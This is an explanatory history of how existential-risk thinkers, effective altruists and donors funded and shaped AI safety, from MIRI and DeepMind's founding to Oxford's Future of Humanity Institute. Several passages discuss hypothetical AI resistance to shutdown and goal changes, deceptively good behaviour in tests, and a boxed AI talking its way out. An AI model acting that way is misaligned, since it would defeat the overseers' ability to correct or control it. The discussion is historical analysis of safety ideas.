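# How existential risk thinkers, effective altruists and their donors shaped AI safety

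## The ideas, the movements and the three ways they gained influence

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with catastrophe and loss of control, meaning the possibility that people build AI systems they can no longer correct or stop. That part grew largely out of a few overlapping communities of transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists, whose members worried about human extinction well before AI was a large industry. A handful of technology entrepreneurs who shared the worry funded it for most of its history. Some of its founders also invested in AI companies, sat on their boards, or advised them or governments.

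The worry is older than the communities. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era soon after.

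### The movements and their founding texts

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, wrote its first modern definition, which he dates to 1990 in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013). *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), recounts that More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy. Their branch of transhumanism, extropianism, added principles such as "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Whether it also included free-market politics was a sensitive question. On the extropians' mailing list, Bostrom (1997) withdrew a claim that every extropian favoured something like anarcho-capitalism,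 and More (1997) thanked him, insisting that shared attitudes and values made someone an extropian. In his 2005 history, Bostrom still described the early years as having a clear libertarian flavour. He thought the mailing list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable.

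The standard definition of existential risk, from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), is a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition owes a good deal to transhumanism. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster, a "crunch", if humanity survived but never became posthuman. He described the world wars and the great epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity recovered from them. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the definition for setting the bar so high that mass violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category.

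The rationalist community formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason from evidence, treat their beliefs as probabilities, and follow arguments even to strange conclusions. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. According to an Agence France-Presse explainer published in Hong Kong's The Standard in October 2026, much of effective altruism's focus on AI came from the rationalists, and the two movements' memberships overlap heavily.

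Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. It goes back to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that because anyone would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, and distance makes no moral difference, people should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A careers project, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011, and that December the Oxford group voted to name its umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism.

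Longtermism was the last of these movements to emerge. MacAskill coined the word in 2017 for the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time", as Steele (2022) reports in *'Longtermism'*. Strong longtermism is the further claim that, in many situations, effects on the long-run future are the most important feature of our actions. Many people could accept the milder version without changing much about their lives. Neither version commits anyone to human enhancement, although a 2025 EA Forum post, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, complains that both outsiders and effective altruists confuse longtermism with transhumanism. Some critics treat all these movements as a single ideology with roots in eugenics.

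### From future people to AI

The longtermist case for working on AI safety has five premises:

1. People who will live in the future count morally as much as people alive now.
2. There could be very many of them.
3. Extinction would prevent all of their lives.
4. Advanced AI could cause extinction, or something equally final.
5. Few people work on preventing this, so one more person or dollar goes a long way.

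Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend most of this chain in a few pages of *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. To argue that future people matter equally, they ask readers to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. Most readers will save the two. Economists have good reason to discount future money, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will then matter less to them, but this reason does not apply to pain.

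Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion people per century, that makes 10^17 people. Greaves and colleagues put the chance of humanity lasting that long at only 0.1%, which leaves an expected 10^14 (100 trillion) future people. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The case for strong longtermism* that even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, it would have over 200,000 years left. At the same birth rate, that comes to 20 trillion people.

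To explain how people can deliberately affect so distant a future, Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, so lowering the chance of extinction this century changes the far future in a predictable direction. They concede that this step depends on a view about population. Someone who cares about making lives good, but sees no value in creating extra good lives, may not think extinction so terrible. AI gives such a person a separate reason to care about the far future, because advanced systems could gain control over human affairs and copy themselves indefinitely, and people would then live under whatever values the systems had.

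These early texts offer less argument for how AI might kill everyone than for their other premises. In 2002 Bostrom gave the subject one paragraph, in which he wrote that programmers might give a superintelligent machine a badly chosen goal, such as solving a mathematical problem. The machine might then turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who had asked for the solution. He ranked sudden extinction scenarios roughly by probability and placed this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

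In 2002, Bostrom found it surprising how little systematic work anyone had done on existential risks. These risks are less neglected now. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader published in Hindustan Times in October 2026, says effective altruists staff the world's leading AI companies and will soon direct billions of dollars. It adds that they helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the resulting competition probably sped up AI. In 2021, Greaves and colleagues had named OpenAI as one of two examples of work to give AI systems the right values.

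### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Long before anyone spoke of longtermism, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out what a large future implies for priorities today. He first calculated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom used estimates that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star and that a human brain performs about 10^17. On these estimates, the supercluster could run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

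A second estimate counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If ten billion people lived around each star, there would be 10^23 people in total, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10^13) lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technological progress, even though all this seems to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than years or decades. If the usable future lasts one billion years and is equally valuable throughout, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity gets there at all gains at least as much. The real span is several billion years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a single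 percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. In his view, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should simply minimise existential risk. Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", referred to the value lost when the future comes late, but later writers mostly use the phrase for a future lost to extinction.

The result assumes that welfare can be added up across people, that it should not be discounted over time, and that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom argued that weaker versions of the first two assumptions would be enough, and he called the third a weak assumption.

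### Tiny probabilities and people now alive

Greaves and colleagues apply the same kind of sum to donations. If £1 billion of grants lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and 10^14 future people are expected, the grants would save an expected billion lives at £1 each. A gift of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best global health charities would save about four with the same money. The 0.001% is an assumption, not an estimate from evidence, but the £1 billion would match the health charities even if it lowered the risk by only four parts in a billion. Nobody can tell whether a project lowers a risk by that much or raises it by the same amount.

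The main objection to the argument is that, when the stakes are large enough, the method can justify almost anything with a probability above zero. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises in return to save 10^29 lives by magic. The passer-by thinks there is a one in 10^20 chance that the stranger will do it. An expected-value calculation still tells him to hand over the wallet, because the expected number of lives saved is a billion. An editorial in Hindustan Times raises this objection against effective altruists, and adds that calculations about trillions of unborn people have margins of error too wide for anyone to weigh them.

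Small probabilities are not always suspect. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century, which on their figures works out at $400 per life. Astronomers can check the estimated frequency of impacts against craters and telescope surveys. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, so the mugging objection is harder to answer for AI.

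Many people who accept the AI risk argument answer that their concern doesn't depend on trillions of future people. They think the danger is large and near, and they appeal only to the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, for example, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and wonders whether an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

The result is quite different if only people alive today count. If the same £1 billion lowers the risk by the same 0.001%, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, the grants save 80,000 lives in expectation, at £12,500 each. The best health charities save a life for around £2,500, which is five times better. If the grants lower the risk by 0.01% instead, they save a life for £1,250 and do better than the charities. The argument from present lives therefore works only if money can lower the risk by a noticeable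 amount. Whether it can is an empirical question, though a very hard one, and the argument's supporters have to defend their answer with evidence about AI.

Bostrom recognised a complication in 2003. People now alive are going to die, and advanced technology might save some of them from ageing, so anyone who counts only their interests has to weigh the danger of moving fast against the deaths that come with moving slowly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this up at length and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's forum version opens with a note that Bostrom had left the question of minimising existential risk for future work, and that other factors would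 matter to an overall verdict. Still, a reader of "Astronomical Waste" would hardly have expected Bostrom to publish a case for accepting such odds, and the difference comes mostly from whose lives he counts.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies the three to get the good done per extra dollar or worker. Importance, or scale, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar or worker increases the resources already there.

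*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might solve 10% or more of an easy problem and 1% of a slow one. The invented example below uses those rates and assumes that smaller increases in resources have proportionally smaller effects.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by a full solution | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share solved by doubling the money | 10% | 1% |
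| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem this solves | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 100 | 1,000 |

Although Problem B is ten times harder, the money does ten times more good there because so few others fund it. The advantage disappears as donors spend more on B. Once spending reaches $1 billion, an extra $1 million saves only ten lives.

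In 2016, 80,000 Hours used the test to rank ten areas, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Risks from AI came first and were rated over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. That ratio is rougher than it looks, because it came from a scoring system in which every two points meant a factor of ten. *Effective Altruism*, an introduction to the test on the blog Thing of Things, admits that very few people try to solve the equation. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. This objection matters for AI because neglect was a large part of the area's early appeal.

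### Ideas, money and positions

People from these movements could influence AI safety by persuading others, paying for work, or holding posts with formal power, and each kind of influence requires a different kind of evidence.

The best evidence that an idea influenced someone is a dated record showing that they did not hold a view, came across a particular book or person, and then acted in a way that the new view explains and the old one does not. Praise is weaker evidence. Elon Musk endorsed MacAskill's book on longtermism in 2022, but he had already helped to create OpenAI in 2015 because he feared what AI might do, so the book cannot explain that decision. People who share effective altruists' opinions may also have got them from a common source, such as Good or Vinge, without meeting an effective altruist.

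Shared vocabulary is also a poor guide to influence. Yudkowsky wrote "effective altruist" in 2007, and the Oxford group chose "effective altruism" in 2011 after a brainstorm and a vote. Some of the Oxford group reportedly read LessWrong, so they may have half-remembered his phrase, or they may have combined the same two common words independently. Nobody seems to know which.

Money leaves better records, since grant databases show who paid whom, how much and when. They don't show whether the recipient did anything differently as a result. Donors choose people who already agree with them, so agreement after a grant is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence is a change in the recipient's work after the money arrived, a condition attached to the grant, or a budget so dependent on one donor that the organisation would have closed without it. If another funder would have paid instead, the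 donor had less influence than the size of the grant suggests.

A position matters because of the powers that come with it. A director with a vote can help dismiss a chief executive or block a deal, whereas an unpaid adviser can only try to persuade. Evidence of this kind of influence would be a decision that went differently because someone used such a power. A position can also create a conflict of interest, where private ties or holdings could bias how someone carries out a duty to others. The conflict exists even if the person never acts on that bias.

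Friendships and marriages alone do not establish influence. The Standard reports that Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded the company. Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. Such close ties make it likely that the two men discussed AI often, but they do not show who persuaded whom, or whether either would have acted differently without the other.

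## The Singularity Institute, its first donors and the founding of DeepMind

The first organisation for AI safety began as an attempt to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Its main thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as an original theorist who never attended college. He wrote on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and later ran his own list, SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for ranking people by how extreme a future they could discuss without alarm.

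In 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people take over invention and change becomes too fast to predict. One of the institute's early projects was Flare, a programming language meant to help people create a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

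### Yudkowsky's change of aim

Until about 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence of any kind, built by any method that might work. He reasoned that if some things really are good, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if nothing is, a world in which AI has killed everyone is no worse than this one. He concluded that nobody would lose by hurrying. The weak step is the assumption that a machine that knew what was good would also do it, since a poker player can work out what an opponent hopes for and use that knowledge to take his money.

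He gave up this position in stages. In 2000 he began to study how programmers might give an AI a morality, at first only as a fallback in case life turned out to be meaningless. In 2001 he accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when he realised that his 1997 proposals, to the extent that they would have worked at all, would have been fatal. He decided that he was not ready to write code and first had to find out how to make such a machine safe. People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, respected programmers who had code or at least a start-up, so this was awkward to admit among them.

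Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and he is the only witness. But donors are very unlikely to have caused the change. The earliest recorded gift from Peter Thiel, the institute's first large donor, dates from 2006, and Yudkowsky did not meet Jaan Tallinn, the next large donor, until 2009.

Yudkowsky tells the story as one of learning from a mistake. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later forum post on the less flattering parts of his record, considers the same question. The post was originally meant to argue that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but it acknowledges doubts about whether the chosen examples were really his main predictions.

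### The technical claims

Yudkowsky's new position rested on two claims about advanced AI. The first was that a capable optimiser need not share human goals. An optimiser predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the action whose result it ranks highest. Better predictions don't change its ranking. A more intelligent machine is therefore better at achieving whatever goal it has, even a badly chosen one like the mathematical problem in Bostrom's 2002 example, and it could kill people in the process without hating them.

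His other claim is that such a machine may improve itself very quickly, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and programs running on them take over the research. The programs take two years to make the next doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each one needs twice as much work as the last, the programs' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and computer speed still doubles every two years.

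If both claims are true, people may get only one attempt to set the machine's goals correctly. They would have to do so before it became powerful, because it could outgrow their control before they noticed a mistake. Yudkowsky called a machine with the right goals "Friendly AI", meaning that it would not wipe people out in pursuit of those goals.

Several later research questions follow from these claims:

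- Can a machine learn what people value, so that nobody has to write it all down?
- Will it keep the same goals when it rewrites its own code?
- Can engineers build an off switch that the machine has no reason to disable or to press?
- Can people confine a system that is cleverer than they are?

Yudkowsky tested the last of these himself in chat sessions from 2002, playing an AI locked in a box while another person played its gatekeeper. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports his claim that he talked his way out in three of five sessions. By 2018 researchers with funding from Tallinn were working on boxes, off switches and ways of teaching machines human values. Others could have reached the same questions from Good's argument without reading Yudkowsky, but *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces the usual division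 of superintelligence into friendly and hostile kinds to a text he wrote in 2001.

Pueyo, an ecologist, thinks this division has done harm because it makes the danger look like only an engineering problem, when it is also a political one. He imagines that engineers have learned to program machines' goals correctly, and that firms then use superintelligence to compete for growth with few legal limits. The machines do what the market rewards. Wages fall to subsistence or disappear, production wrecks the environment, and even the owners of capital become unnecessary. Yudkowsky's claims may still be correct, but solving the problem he posed would not solve the one Pueyo describes.

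### An argument with a future founder of DeepMind

Shane Legg was among the readers who disputed Yudkowsky's essay in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Legg thought that anyone who tried to make AGI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race to build it.

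Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be a separate module. He saw it as the problem of building AGI with most possible designs ruled out as unstable, and thought researchers could not see that problem clearly until they stopped thinking about their rivals. Legg answered that, in that case, Yudkowsky's small group had chosen a harder version of the problem and fewer methods for solving it. Legg argued that the group was therefore unlikely to finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future.

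Both men took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about whether a cautious person should join the race to build AGI. Much of the later history of AI safety depends on that question. Legg's argument for joining is strongest if somebody will build AGI soon whatever cautious people do, and weakest if their joining brings the date forward.

### How Tallinn came to the cause

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to found Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. It predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's articles and posts, more than a thousand in all, and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 they talked for four hours in a restaurant near San Francisco airport. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute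 a cheque for $5,000.

The essays seem to have persuaded Tallinn before that conversation, and the meeting perhaps settled what he would do about the risk. In his email, as quoted by Popular Science, he already agreed that preparing for AI to overtake people was "one of the top tasks for humanity", though Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes him as a sceptic until the meeting. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, he named self-improvement as the argument that had mattered most and said he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, so this claim of influence is among the best supported in this history.

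Tallinn then used his reputation to support the cause. He told the same audience that the philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone known for practical work in software did. Price and Tallinn later founded a research centre at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees. Terah Lyons, then head of the Partnership on AI, questioned Tallinn's priorities. She told Popular Science that if people neglected nearer problems such as biased algorithms, they might build a world they did not want to live in. She added that some of these problems were early forms of the ones superintelligence might bring.

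### What the donors gave

The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives these totals for some of its largest named donors, as of 30 April 2026:

| Donor | Total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 |
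| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |

For donors who have given in the past five years, a group that excludes Thiel, MIRI's figures include any matching funds that their gifts attracted, so the donors themselves may have given less. Its figure for Tallinn leaves out money that he gave through others. Longterm Wiki, a database of grants, lists him as the source of a 2020 grant to MIRI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If all of that fund's money had been his, he would have given about $5 million.

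Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave much less than Open Philanthropy, but he gave when the institute had few other backers. The dates of his gifts are hard to establish, as Timelines Wiki acknowledges. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a life-extension website, reports that he offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations, and half of a $400,000 match in May 2007. The page also says that he joined the institute's advisory board, apparently without a vote.

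His money also helped pay for the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which began in 2006 at Stanford University. The institute was six years old by then and might well have survived without him, though it would probably have been smaller. The conference seems less likely to have happened without his support.

### How Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel

The Summit brought together people who feared superhuman AI and people who were eager for it. The San Francisco Chronicle called the first one a coming-out party for transhumanism. According to the journalist Hal Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said in his 2009 talk that his biggest worry was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

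In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former games designer, gave a talk at the Summit. He argued that AGI researchers should copy the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep, but not its wiring. His opening slide was the first public use of the name DeepMind. Hodson writes that the talk was a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel.

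Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked to him about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. According to Business Insider, citing a New York Times report, Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. He later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the sum as £1.4 million, roughly the same at the exchange rate of the time, out of £2 million the company raised.

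It is well documented that Thiel supplied 70% of DeepMind's first money and that the founders met him through a conference run by a safety institute. There is no good evidence that he invested for the sake of safety, and his 2009 talk suggests a simpler motive. No one knows whether the founders would have found another backer. Hassabis clearly thought Thiel was worth a year's preparation, which suggests that few investors were willing to fund AGI in 2010.

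When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, early investors earned a return of 5,000%. If Thiel earned the same return, his profit was about £70 million, dozens of times what his foundation has given to MIRI.

### Tallinn's seat at DeepMind

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. He has written that his fund joined the second and third funding rounds, though some biographies wrongly place him in the first. By his account, the fund ended up with about 1% of the company, which was worth around $6 million at Google's price. He also served as a director, which gave him a say in running the company that a 1% stake alone would not have. He did not hide his role, which his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, lists alongside his work on existential risk.

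He bought shares in a company whose product he feared because, he told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, which introduces a 2023 interview with him, also cites his wish for a say in decisions at organisations that might take too much risk.

A worried investor can displace a careless one only if the company limits how much money it accepts. If it takes money from both, the worried investor has just helped it move faster. A board seat is a better argument for investing, because it carries a vote, but that argument would be easier to believe if anyone had described a decision that Tallinn changed. Hodson's magazine spoke to 25 people for its history of DeepMind, and the article does not mention Tallinn.

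In 2018 Tallinn said that companies planning to do fundamental AI research and then profit from it face a conflict between the two aims, and that the plan almost never works. In Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019), he vouched for the skill of DeepMind's safety staff. But he thought OpenAI was better placed because its founders had worried about safety from the start, while DeepMind had "tacked this capability on later". By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He said that AI companies that were worried in private avoided any public step that would deal with the problem.

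### The ethics board

The sale to Google ended any power DeepMind's outside shareholders had. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep the company separate from its new owner. Hodson reports, citing an anonymous source familiar with the deal, that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement giving an Ethics Board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. The source said the agreement had solid legal force. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. Five years after the sale, the companies had still not publicly named its members, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

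On paper, this was the strongest safety power that anyone in the early circle obtained. It also served the founders' wish to run their own company, a motive that is hard to separate from their concern for safety. A board that included the founders could keep Google from taking control of AGI, but it offered outsiders less protection against the founders.

DeepMind's health division is an example of what can happen to such arrangements when a parent company has its own plans. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review the division's work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. People familiar with the event say Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director; DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as unusually open because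 its members could speak publicly. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

Hodson describes no decision that the Ethics Board had made by 2019, which is unsurprising if its authority would begin only once AGI existed. That year Tallinn told Palladium that Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, had no safety researchers and a culture that discouraged the subject. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 and does not appear to have said whether the agreement survived.

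### From research to a call for a halt

The institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and became MIRI the following month. It stopped running conferences and concentrated on mathematical and technical research. Soares (2015), its executive director, announced a summer fundraiser to enlarge the research team. The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser.

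Larger donors soon became more important to the institute. Holden Karnofsky had published a long critique of it in 2012, but Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he later led, became its biggest funder. Most of Open Philanthropy's money had arrived by July 2022. Cryptocurrency investors supplied much of the institute's other funding, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous one as a new donor in 2026.

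MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for this in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The position follows quite directly from Yudkowsky's conclusion about his own plans in 2002, that nobody should go ahead until they know it is safe. He now applies that conclusion to everyone. A halt would stop the work Hassabis asked Thiel to fund in 2010, as well as the work of Anthropic, the AI company in which Tallinn later led an early investment round. Tallinn has funded both sides of this dispute. He told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, and that he was not sure anyone should be doing what it does.

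## The Oxford institute, Elon Musk's gift and the first academic grants

Nick Bostrom developed ideas very similar to those Yudkowsky had developed outside universities, but he did so at Oxford, in a research institute that a computing entrepreneur paid for. He then presented them in a bestselling book. Six months after it came out, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, and much of the money went to the first grants openly meant to bring mainstream academics into the field.

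### From transhumanism to an Oxford institute

The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998, grew to some 4,400 members, according to Edge, a website where scientists publish essays. By 2001 he was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that the entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case for an institute to the university's fundraisers. According to institute legend, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, and an old colleague says in *The misfit prodigy*, a chapter of a book by Ough, that Martin was "blown away".

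In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at that time the largest gift in its history. A small part of it set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years, with Bostrom as director. It lasted nearly nineteen. Anders Sandberg, a former extropian who joined in 2006, wrote its final report. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives these figures for its main funders:

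| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

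FHI was four years older than Giving What We Can, and effective altruists did not found it. It probably would not have existed without Martin's money. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home in some discipline, as Sandberg points out, and FHI's subject had none of these.

The early funders also affected what FHI studied. The European Union paid for its first big project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin later paid for research into whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg admits that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant removed that pressure. It was more than three times the combined amount that Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016, and it came without such restrictions on topics.

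FHI also helped the rationalists find an audience. In November 2006 it launched the blog Overcoming Bias, where Tallinn read Yudkowsky's posts and from which LessWrong later grew. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

### The argument of "Superintelligence"

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke.

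The book builds on two claims that Bostrom had published in a journal in 2012. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is Yudkowsky's point that greater intelligence does not make a machine kinder. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It will make more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it controls more energy and raw material. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would have the same reasons to resist its owners and take what they need to live.

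Bostrom then argued that the first superintelligence might improve so fast that no rival could catch up, and that it could then take control of the world. He thought good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good goals, because a weak machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist being shut down. He expected limits on what a machine can do, such as confining it, to work only for a time. Like Yudkowsky, he concluded that people would have to get a superintelligence's goals right in advance.

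Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, raised one of the more serious objections in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. Companies could instead use many separate services, each doing a limited task. A translation service that stops when it finishes the page has little reason to seize power. Drexler's alternative is less reassuring if customers would rather buy one system that can run a whole project.

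Pueyo disputes the book's economics. Bostrom thought a superintelligent economy would be so large that even a tiny share would make people rich. Pueyo replies that food and other essentials might stay scarce while everything else grew. The prices of these essentials would then rise with the economy, and a tiny share would buy very little.

Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. The following year he and Musk helped found OpenAI. The timing suggests the book may have influenced both men, though their praise alone doesn't prove that it did.

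### Whom FHI trained and advised

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Jan Leike worked there before leading alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and then moving to Anthropic. Allan Dafoe started a programme on the governance of AI in 2017, which became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI also organised a workshop that led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner, later a director of OpenAI.

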